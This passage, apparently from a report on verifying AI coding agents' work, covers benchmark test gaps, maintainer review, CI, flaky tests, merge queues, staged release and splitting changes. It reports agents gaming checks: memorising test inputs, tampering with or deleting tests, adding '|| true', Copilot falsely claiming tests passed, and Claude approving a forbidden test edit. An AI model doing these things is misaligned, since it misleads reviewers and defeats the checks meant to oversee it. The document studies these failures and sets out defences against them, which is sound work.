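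In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. They then strengthened the tests for each of the 500 tasks by having GPT-5 write new ones from the bug report, the human-written fix and the original tests. GPT-5 also loosened any new tests that depended on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. They used a program to find the lines that the fix could affect within the same function or class, and GPT-5 wrote tests for those that no test had run yet.

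Next, the model wrote mutants of the human fix that were subtly wrong but passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the bug report and whether it was equivalent to the human fix. If a wrong mutant passed all the tests so far, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant failed a test, GPT-5 relaxed that test.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place. The initial new tests rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251.

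Stronger tests can also reject good code. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 were too strict, because they checked for details of the human fix that the task did not require. The totals above include these tasks after correction. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the original total.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One task asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, but the original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. In 25 patches, agents left out the conversion, so a numeric password would cause an error. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, using the human fix as the oracle. Whether a user would agree depends on whether anyone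 sets a numeric password.

They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. Of these, 47 had logic errors, 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others, and only one had an off-by-one error. If this sample is typical, the faults that get past a test suite are more often like the double charge than the retry count.

The scores are now out of date. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent on 1 September, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the results are so close to the maximum. Newer agents may produce fewer plausible-but-wrong patches, but their higher scores cannot show this because they come from the same weak tests. Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents scored much lower to begin with, the same method reduced scores by an average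 of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

More recent work on other collections has found similar results. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 17,861 tasks meant for training coding agents. For every task, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. An AI agent then tried to write plausible patches that did not fix the problem, and for 5,351 tasks, or 30 percent, such a patch still passed. This figure is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, so it does not show how often agents write such patches when they are trying to fix the problem. Liu and colleagues also found 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the bug report never mentioned.

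### Whether maintainers would merge them

Maintainers can also judge patches that pass the tests. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They used GitHub to review 296 patches by five AI models and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. By METR's counts, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good patches were failing the tests. This happened for only one of the 27 tasks involved.

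The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, and perhaps with their own earlier decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

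Maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Poor quality can justify a rejection without making the pull request's claim false, so the rejections do not show that half of the patches were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing patches that maintainers said did not work properly. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. Maintainers may also have missed faults, since they judged the patches mainly by reading them.

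The conditions differed from ordinary review in ways that could affect the result in either direction. Because METR had rebuilt old versions of the projects, the maintainers had no CI, and METR instead told them that the patches had passed automated tests. They may have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. But the models had only one attempt, while the human authors had been able to revise their work after feedback. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

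The closest newer results use a different method. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each achieved a "tasteful solve" on 34.7 percent of the tasks in its Senior SWE-Bench. A tasteful solve is meant to be a higher standard than passing tests. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between 34.7 and 97 percent could reflect harder problems as much as stricter judgement.

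### When the agent writes its own tests

The tests in these benchmarks came from people who knew what the code should do. In the payment change, the same agent wrote the loop and its test, so both can contain the same misreading of the request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes both the product and its check fail. It adds that even when an agent's code is right, its tests may cover only the behaviour the agent considered, so a later change can break other behaviour unnoticed. The shop's checkout code had this problem before the agent's change, because it handled timeouts correctly but no test checked that it did.

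Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much an agent's own code misleads it when it writes tests. They had five language models solve short programming tasks and kept solutions whose faults were fairly hard to detect. In one condition, a model wrote tests in a conversation where the faulty code appeared as its own earlier answer. In the other, it saw only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

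Tests written after the code detected about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent. For every model, average line coverage differed by less than two percentage points between the two kinds of tests, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference in detection. Neither giving the model the description along with the code nor asking it to reason step by step helped much. Tests written from the description were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour but still detected more faults, which suggests that their expected results were more accurate. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3 percent of the tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

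Writing the tests first is therefore a sensible precaution, but it still left three quarters of the faults undetected. The models were also fairly small or old by late-2026 standards, and the tasks were much simpler than a change to a real codebase. At the shop, an agent that began with the words "retry up to three times" might have written the test with three timeouts and found its own mistake, or it might have read the phrase as three attempts in all. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation from its code or explanations. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether the second agent also needs to run on a different model.

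Agents can also change tests that people wrote. Suppose the shop did have a test that checked whether timed-out orders reach the reconciliation queue. The test would have failed on the agent's loop, and the agent could have fixed the loop or edited the test to accept `PaymentFailed`. CI would pass in both cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls such an edit test-oracle tampering, a category that includes skipping tests and altering expected outputs. The edit appears in the diff, but the reviewer has to judge whether the request justified it, because editing a test is proper when a change is supposed to alter the behaviour the test checks.

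Merged pull requests do not suggest that agents routinely weaken or delete tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared agent-assisted with human-authored pull requests, using 114,134 that were merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. The odds that a pull request added tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent had taken part. The odds that it modified existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds that it deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. These counts do not show which edits weakened a test, and they exclude pull requests that maintainers rejected.

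An agent can also fit its code too closely to the tests without changing them. To measure this, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature on its own. The researchers hid other tests, which combined the same features and required nothing new. Every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. Claude Code's, for example, were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

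In an extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but most of it need not involve cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating. An agent can build each feature in good faith and still make mistakes in how the features interact, much as the payment loop fails only in combination with the checkout code and the client.

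A team can use the same method by keeping some tests hidden from the agent, preferably tests that run several parts of the program together. These tests stay independent only as long as the agent does not learn the results, because once it revises its code in response to a failure, it is working to pass that test too.

Property-based testing makes testing less dependent on examples the agent chose. The tester states a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule could again be that no order leads to more than one charge, and the tool would choose which replies the fake provider loses or delays. The agent's loop breaks this rule so often that the tool would find a case almost at once. The tool still tries only some inputs, whereas a proof would cover them all. Because the inputs are not drawn from real use, a clean run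 does not give the shop a 3/n bound on the failure rate for real payments.

Agents can write such tests themselves, and the tests depend less on the code if the agents take the rules from documentation. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports that an agent working mostly in this way found 65 new bugs, all confirmed by maintainers, in ten established programs, including compilers and databases. Most of the bugs it reported were wrong results, which nobody can detect without an oracle. But its inputs reached less of the compilers' code than those from mature random program generators. It also could not easily check rules about behaviour that doesn't appear in the program's output. A double charge is one example, unless the test can see the provider's records.

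### Tests that reject correct code

Generated tests used to screen pull requests also have to let correct changes through. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements on 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for each task's bug report, then ran the tests on the original code, a reference fix, and 82,579 patches by coding agents. The benchmarks' official tests classified 27,749 of these patches as correct and 54,830 as incorrect.

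GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most bad patches, rejecting 88.6 percent of them, but they accepted only 50.2 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1 percent of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5 percent of the correct ones. The researchers also counted the tasks where the tests made no mistakes, which meant failing on the original code, passing on the reference fix, and judging every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 9.2 percent of tasks. This standard is very demanding because each task had an average of 133 patches.

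In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, as it should. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The bug report did not specify either behaviour. The "correct" and "incorrect" labels depend on the official tests, so some may be wrong, even though Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose tests looked weak or too tied to one solution. They also removed tasks that most agents found easy, so results might be better on everyday changes.

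To see what these rates would mean for a reviewer, suppose that an agent submits 100 patches and 80 of them are correct:

| Tests used to screen the patches | Correct patches that pass | Incorrect patches that pass | Share of passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's | 61 | 5 | 92% |

Either set of tests would make a pass more trustworthy. But GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would reject 40 correct patches along with the 18 incorrect ones, and someone would have to check each of the 58 to find out whether the code or the test was wrong.

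## What continuous integration and staged release add

A coding agent can run the shop's tests in its own workspace and report that they passed. For every pull request, continuous integration (CI) runs the tests again, along with several other checks, on a machine the agent does not control. After the merge, the shop can limit how many customers the new code reaches while engineers watch for trouble.

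### One run, step by step

A CI run begins with a clean checkout, which copies only the committed files onto a fresh temporary machine. Code that depends on a file the agent forgot to commit therefore fails, even if it worked in the agent's workspace. The build step installs the libraries the program needs and, in many languages, compiles the code. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function expects a number. Static analysis searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Then the test suite runs, and security scanners look for problems such as passwords in the code or libraries with known weaknesses.

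Each step reports a status on the pull request. Project administrators can mark some steps as required, and the hosting service then blocks the merge until those steps pass. A failure in any other step produces only a warning.

| Step | What it helps to establish | What it finds in the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean checkout | The code works outside the agent's workspace | Nothing, because no file is missing |
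| Build | The code can run, and other code still builds with it | Nothing |
| Type checks | The new code and its callers still fit together | Nothing, because `take_payment` still takes an order and returns a receipt |
| Static analysis | The code has no faults that match a known pattern | Probably nothing |
| Tests | The described behaviour works (new tests) and other behaviour is unchanged (existing tests) | Nothing, because they all pass |
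| Security scans | The change adds no known weakness | Nothing |
| Required status checks | Nothing new, but they block the merge if a required step fails | No reason to block the merge |

Most of these steps help answer the second and third of the four questions: whether the code behaves as described and whether everything else stays the same. CI can confirm that the tests pass, but it does not otherwise compare the description with the diff, and it cannot check whether the shop wanted the behaviour.

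The programming language affects what a build can find. Python doesn't require callers to catch or declare exceptions, but in Java a programmer can make `PaymentFailed` a "checked" exception. The compiler then rejects any caller that neither catches the error nor declares that it may pass it on, so the build would have failed at the checkout code and exposed the lost orders.

Static analysis is best at finding faults that are recognisable from the code alone. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test of several tools on 31 planted defects. In one Python pull request with four broken function calls, the free tool Pylint found all four and SonarQube found one. None of the tools raised a false alarm on the lines changed by five clean pull requests. But the call in the payment loop charges the customer twice because it succeeds every time it runs, so it is not broken in this sense.

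### What CI adds to tests and what it inherits

CI runs the tests in a known environment on every change and leaves a record that the author did not write. That record is especially useful when the author is an agent. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a pull request in which a developer asked Copilot to migrate some user-interface tests. When CI failed, Copilot replied that it had resolved the issue and that all tests were now passing, but CI failed again. After more attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match the component's behaviour, and they passed. The developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing.

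CI inherits every gap in the tests, however. The agent's payment test uses a stand-in that charges no money, and running it on a clean machine does not change that. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) used mutation testing to grade the checks meant to detect whether agents had broken existing behaviour. It recorded breakage in 13 percent of cases where the checks could detect planted faults, 8 percent where the checks were "blind" to them, and none where the checks were "vacuous". The last figure is probably zero because the checks missed the breakage, not because the agents were safer.

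A release gate can report a pass even when some of its checks did not run. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a gate that did so after 48 seconds. One part ran neither of its two checks, and another ran only six of its eight. The checks needed a data store that was not ready, and the gate recorded the resulting errors as "unavailable" instead of as failures. The only outward sign was the short run time, which would normally be welcome. Comparing the number of checks that ran with the number expected would have exposed the problem. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also ties each verdict to the exact version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment, so that nobody can mistake a pass on an earlier version for a pass on the current one.

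### Changes that pass alone and fail together

CI usually tests a pull request against the main codebase as it stood when the tests ran. If another change merges after that, nobody has tested the two together.

Suppose one pull request fixes the shop's double charge by using the order number as the request identifier for every payment attempt. Another agent's pull request lets customers receive an order in two parcels, and calls `take_payment` when each one ships. Each change works on its own, the first because an order has only one payment, and the second because the client still makes a new identifier for every call. Once both have merged, the second parcel's payment has the same identifier as the first's, so the provider treats it as a repeat and the customer gets the second parcel without paying for it.

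When two changes edit different lines, the merge tool reports no conflict, but the merged code can still behave incorrectly. Researchers call this a semantic conflict. *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015) gives an example from a logging library. One developer added a filtered log, while another rewrote the method that records several messages at once so that it no longer called the method for recording a single message. The changes merged without a conflict, but the filter did not work as expected.

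A merge queue is meant to catch such cases before they reach the main codebase. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, the queue first combines each pull request with the current main codebase and with whatever is waiting ahead of it, and then runs the required checks on the result. At the shop, it would run:

```
main + identifier change                    passes
main + identifier change + parcel change    fails
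```

The parcel change would then have to leave the queue for revision. But the second run fails only if some test pays for two parcels through a fake provider that detects repeated identifiers. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) reports that tests can find semantic conflicts but miss a significant share.

GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains that a team has to configure CI to run on the merge queue's combined versions. The team can also let a pull request that failed its own checks merge if the last pull request in its group passes, because that last run covers the whole group.

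Testing one combination at a time would be slow, so queues usually test several at once on the assumption that earlier changes will pass. If one fails, the changes behind it need testing again. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Uber's SubmitQueue, which can test a change both with and without the earlier ones. Three changes that might affect one another can require seven runs: one for the first, two for the second and four for the third. The total for n changes is 2ⁿ − 1, so SubmitQueue predicts which results it will need and skips the other runs. It also tests independent changes in parallel. Uber has more than 4,000 engineers and processes tens of thousands of changes a month, but a much smaller team could have the same problem if its agents open many pull requests at once.

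### Unreliable tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on a network connection. Even very low failure rates add up. Suppose the shop has 2,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs:

```
chance that all 2,000 pass       = (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 82%
chance of at least one failure   ≈ 18%
```

Nearly one CI run in five would then fail even if the code was correct. This assumes that the tests fail independently, which is often untrue. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75 percent belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If the shop's tests were grouped the same way and the tests in each cluster always failed together, random failures would affect only about 6 percent of runs.

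Developers usually rerun CI after a suspicious failure. If 18 percent of runs fail at random, the chance of two such failures in a row is only about 3 percent. But reruns can also let faulty code through. Suppose a change introduces a timing fault that makes a test fail half the time. If the team accepts any pass within four attempts, the fault gets through 94 percent of the time.

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected nearly 4.9 million CI runs from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 of them, not counting runs that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. In about two thirds of these reruns, part of the run both passed and failed on unchanged code. Such flaky runs were less than 1 percent of all runs, but this count leaves out random failures that nobody reran. More than 10,000 of the flaky runs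 needed at least two reruns before the result changed. The median wait for a final result was two hours for rerun builds and two minutes for the others.

A failure can also be genuine but unrelated to the pull request, for example because someone else's change broke the main codebase. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) measured how long developers in seven Apache projects took to declare a failure unrelated. The project medians ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours of elapsed time, which includes nights and time spent on other work. In one case, developers decided after about 19 hours that the failing tests were unrelated and said they would commit the change anyway.

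They may well have been right. But if a team often merges despite failures, its engineers can easily dismiss a real one. If the shop had a test for the reconciliation queue, its failure would appear in the checkout tests, far from the lines the agent changed, and a busy reviewer might assume it was unrelated. A better approach is to check whether the failing test runs any of the changed code. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) describes DeFlaker, a tool that treats a new failure as probably flaky if the test runs none of that code. The queue test would run the changed code in `take_payment`, so the reviewer would have a reason to investigate.

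Agents may be adding to the problem of flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' test files with people's and found more code patterns associated with flakiness in the agents' files (0.41 per file against 0.30). Many of these patterns involved reading files or using random values. But these are counts of patterns, and a test containing one may never fail at random.

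### How agents' pull requests fare

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 99,930 completed CI runs on pull requests by five agents. About 75 percent of the runs succeeded, with rates ranging from 64 percent for OpenAI Codex to more than 81 percent for Devin. These rates do not rank the agents by skill, because the agents worked on different projects with different checks. The study had no human comparison group.

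Maintainers seem to pay attention to CI results. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and estimated that each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15 percent. They also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 17 percent of the rejections mainly to a CI or test failure. Another 38 percent had closed without meaningful human review.

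Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers, the most active contributors to a project, merged 11.2 percent of their agent pull requests without running any checks, compared with 19.1 percent for other developers. Some of these projects may have had few checks to run. All three studies use pull requests from 2025, so current agents may do better.

An agent whose pull request fails a check can fix the code or weaken the check. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* calls weakening the check "CI gaming" and gives the examples of removing tests, skipping the step that checks code style, and adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the step succeed even when the tests fail. The guide warns that some agents do this but does not estimate how many. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes disabling and deleting tests as well documented, and cites a proposal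 to stop agents from changing tests at all.

The available counts suggest that blatant cases are uncommon in ordinary work. Milanese found that merged pull requests with agent involvement were less likely than others to delete tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents completed 504 steps of programming work and edited test files in 445 of them, as the tasks required. None added a marker to skip a test, and the agents' versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. There may also be a legitimate reason to delete a test. Milanese cites a study that predates coding agents, which found that when tests failed after a change, people deleted them more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

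Agents may be more likely to neglect tests that pass. Milanese describes a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents were working from failures, so they had no signal that these tests needed changing. CI also relies on failures and would not flag such tests.

An agent can also approve a weaker check that someone else proposes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated software release in which the release owner asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a test. Claude refused because this would have left "a checker with no tests at all". The owner then proposed commenting out only the failing line, and Claude approved that as a much narrower change, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. This was a single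 run, but a human reviewer might find the same compromise reasonable.

### Why changes to the checks need their own approval

The instructions for a CI run are usually stored in the same repository as the code, so one pull request can change both. CI often uses the pull request's version of the instructions, so an agent that adds `|| true` to the test command can make the test step pass even when tests fail.

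In Ghaleb's data, about 7 percent of agent pull requests changed the CI configuration. CI runs for these pull requests succeeded 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for the others. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code, but the success rate is weak evidence for this because loosening a check also makes it more likely to pass.

A team can require a named owner to approve any change to CI files, test settings or coverage thresholds, and make sure that an agent cannot give this approval. A ban on such changes would be excessive because many are legitimate, such as moving to a newer version of Python. GitHub advises reviewers to read these changes before any application code. They should ask for an explicit justification if tests have disappeared, coverage thresholds have changed, or a step now runs only under certain conditions.

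Putting changes to the checks in a separate pull request also helps, because the old checks then test the new code and a reviewer can consider the new checks without pressure to merge a waiting feature. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) raises a related concern about pull requests that change an application and its deployment settings together, which introduce dependencies between the two that nobody has verified. CI systems may also hold passwords and have permission to publish software, so a configuration mistake can do harm even if nobody merges the code.

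### Checking after the merge

Staged release exposes new code to customers gradually. One method is a feature flag, a setting that turns the new code on or off without another release. Another is a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. Engineers monitor both versions, and if the new one does worse, they roll back by returning all traffic to the old version.

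Keeping the share small protects customers, but it also limits what engineers can learn. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000, and the new version has handled 5,000 requests:

```
chance that the fault has appeared = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%
```

A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 requests would more likely than not fail to appear in a staged release that handles 5,000 requests. By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of it appearing at least once takes about 30,000 requests. Even if the fault did appear once, engineers could miss it. If 1 percent of requests fail for other reasons, they would expect about 50 failures in 5,000 requests, and random variation could easily make it 43 or 57, so one more would not stand out.

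The payment change would be hard to catch this way. Suppose again that the shop handles 100,000 payments a month, and that the provider takes the money but loses the reply in one out of 1,000. A canary release with 5 percent of the traffic would handle about 170 payments in a day. The chance of at least one double charge among them is about 15 percent.

To find the double charge, the shop would also have to compare its orders with the provider's record of charges. The share of successful payments would probably rise, because the retries turn some timeouts into receipts, and the reconciliation queue would get shorter, because timed-out orders no longer reach it. Both changes would look like improvements. The lost orders might be easier to notice, since each one leaves an uncaught `PaymentFailed` error in the logs.

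*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) covers 38 test runs of an application built on a language model, each ending in a decision about whether to release that version. With its full set of measurements, the gate blocked both versions that had severe failures. Without the measurement of whether answers had supporting evidence, both would have been released. Conventional CI alone would have let all 38 through.

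Rollback works well for faults whose effects end when the code stops running. If a change slows down the product pages, they are fast again once the old version is back. But returning to the old payment code does not refund customers who paid twice. Staff would have to search the provider's records for them, and some might already have paid overdraft fees. The lost orders would not return to the reconciliation queue either. Rollback also cannot unsend an email or restore deleted data, and it can cause new trouble if the new version saved records in a format the old one cannot read.

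For effects like these, the shop needs safeguards that work before anyone notices a fault. One is reusing the request identifier, but the shop's program could still crash after the provider has taken the money and before the program has recorded the result. Jarmak therefore describes saving the intended action and its identifier before acting, so that whatever takes over can retry with the same identifier. If the outside service does not recognise repeated requests, somebody has to reconcile its records with the shop's, which is harder when timed-out orders never reach the queue.

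## Splitting work into small changes

Decomposition means dividing a change into parts that somebody can check separately. It limits how much new behaviour a reviewer has to judge at once.

The simplest way to split work is into small, independent pull requests. If a task covers both the payment retry and the phone number on the confirmation page, the agent can submit them separately. The team can then merge either one first, or reject one and keep the other.

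When one part depends on another, the agent can stack its pull requests, building each on the branch of the one below. Reviewers can read the whole stack at once, but the team has to merge it from the bottom up.

An engineer can also approve a plan before the agent writes any code. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) explains that agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which they explore the codebase and then propose which files to change and how. This lets the engineer judge the design before checking the code, though the code may still arrive as one large diff.

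### Why size makes review harder

Suppose a change has 12 parts, such as functions and settings, and any two of them might affect each other. A reviewer then has 66 pairs to consider. With 24 parts there would be 276, so doubling the size roughly quadruples the pairs. Dividing the 12 parts into three groups of four gives:

```
all 12 parts together:     12 × 11 / 2       = 66 pairs
within the three groups:   3 × (4 × 3 / 2)   = 18 pairs
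between the groups:        66 − 18           = 48 pairs
```

Someone reviewing one group has only six pairs to consider, but the 48 pairs between the three groups remain. Unless the team states an interface for each group, specifying what the other groups can rely on it to do, reviewers still have to examine all 66 pairs. With interfaces, a reviewer can check that one group meets its own interface and rely on the others to meet theirs.

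The count exaggerates the problem for most real code, where many parts never affect each other. It also leaves out code that the change does not edit. The payment change is seven lines long, and its two serious faults come from interactions with files outside the diff. Making it shorter would not help, but splitting it can if each step has to state what it needs from the rest of the program.

### The payment change in three steps

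Here is one way to divide the work:

| Step | Change | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable identifier | `take_payment` makes one request identifier and passes it to `charge`, which sends it to the provider | Calls to `charge` with the same identifier send the provider the same identifier, and the checkout works as before |
| 2. Retries | `take_payment` repeats the call after a timeout | It makes up to four attempts, all with one identifier, and raises `PaymentTimeout` if they all time out |
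| 3. Error type | `PaymentFailed` replaces `PaymentTimeout` in `take_payment` and in the code that catches it | Orders that never get a reply still reach the reconciliation queue |

Each claim is about one of the three original faults. The first step edits the payment client and the third edits the checkout code, so a reviewer now sees the two files that the original diff left out. The claim for the second step gives the number of attempts, which anyone can compare with the loop.

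Separating the third step also lets reviewers consider whether the shop needs a new kind of error, which nobody requested. The original pull request combined it with the retries, but now the team can reject it and keep the other two steps.

The order matters because the shop might release its code after any merge. If the retries went in first, customers could pay twice until the identifier change was merged. The third step has to update `take_payment` and the checkout code together, since a release with only one of those edits would lose orders.

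### When correct steps make a faulty whole

"Stable identifier" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the agent writing the first step has `charge` make one identifier per call and reuse it whenever the network library resends a request. The agent writing the retries expects one identifier per payment:

```
step 1 guarantees:   one identifier per call to charge
step 2 assumes:      one identifier per payment
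```

Each step does what its author meant. The first passes a test that calls `charge` once, and the second passes a test with a stand-in client. But together they bring back the double charge, because the loop calls `charge` several times.

The whole change is correct only if each step guarantees what the other steps assume about it. Computer scientists call this kind of check assume-guarantee reasoning. The team can write each assumption in the pull request description, where the reviewer of the step it concerns can confirm or dispute it. The team also needs to test the finished stack with the shop's own client and the fake provider.

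*Late Autumn* (2026) reports a case in which AI agents adapted a program that plans routes for warehouse robots. The final patches were chains of 13 to 49 small commits that an expert could review one at a time. In one patch, a preliminary simulation stops after 880 milliseconds, and the main search then starts with a new one-second deadline. Both parts are limited, but nothing guarantees that the whole call stays within its time limit. Human review found this problem, which the program's score had not revealed.

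Small steps can also show reviewers which parts of a change need the most attention. In another patch from the same project, seven of 24 steps only adjusted a constant, ten were local rules that an expert could verify from first principles, and the other seven needed careful review.

### Experiments on tangled changes

Researchers call a change tangled when it serves several purposes, such as fixing a bug and reorganising nearby code. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. They estimate that only 17 to 32 percent of the changes altered code to fix the bug, but much of the rest was tests and documentation, which reviewers usually want alongside a fix. For production code alone, the estimate was 66 to 87 percent.

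*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agents also combine tasks, doing so in nearly 40 percent of their pull requests, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejection. The paper recommends giving an agent one small, self-contained task or asking it for a sequence of pull requests.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of whether splitting changes helps reviewers. In the experiment, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed two changes to a small Java game. One change added behaviour for an enemy character, and the other moved a method that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. Together, the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects.

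| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Participants who reviewed split changes found slightly fewer defects than those who reviewed unsplit ones, though chance could easily explain the difference. The drop in false alarms is the only statistically significant result in the table, and it rests on seven comments in total. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran several tests without adjusting for how many there were. The groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

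Screen recordings show that participants with separate pull requests more often opened related files before judging the code, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. At the shop, opening related files could lead a reviewer to the payment client.

The experiment had only 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A change of 100 lines may also be too small for tangling to cause much trouble. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, was more favourable to splitting. Students did better on review tasks when related changes were grouped, and took about as long. There is some evidence that splitting makes reviews more accurate, but little that it helps people find more faults.

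### Splitting an agent's patch afterwards

If an agent has already produced a large patch, another agent can split it into smaller commits. This is harder than sorting the edits by topic, because the program should still run after each commit. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that replaces the storage option `local` with `sqlite`. One edit changes the list of available options, and another changes the default. If these edits are in separate commits, the program won't load after the first one, whichever it is, because the default refers to an option that isn't on the list.

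The tool RucTangle prompts an agent to group a patch's edits into ordered commits, then checks after each commit that the project's tests can load. If they cannot, it tries a different order, prompts the agent to revise the grouping, and as a last resort merges neighbouring commits. Its developers tested it on 131 patches by Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 350 added lines. It produced a median of eight commits per patch, and every version passed the check. With four other methods, 20.6 to 37.4 percent of the commit histories included a version that failed. The check is fairly weak, however, because a test can load and still fail when it runs.

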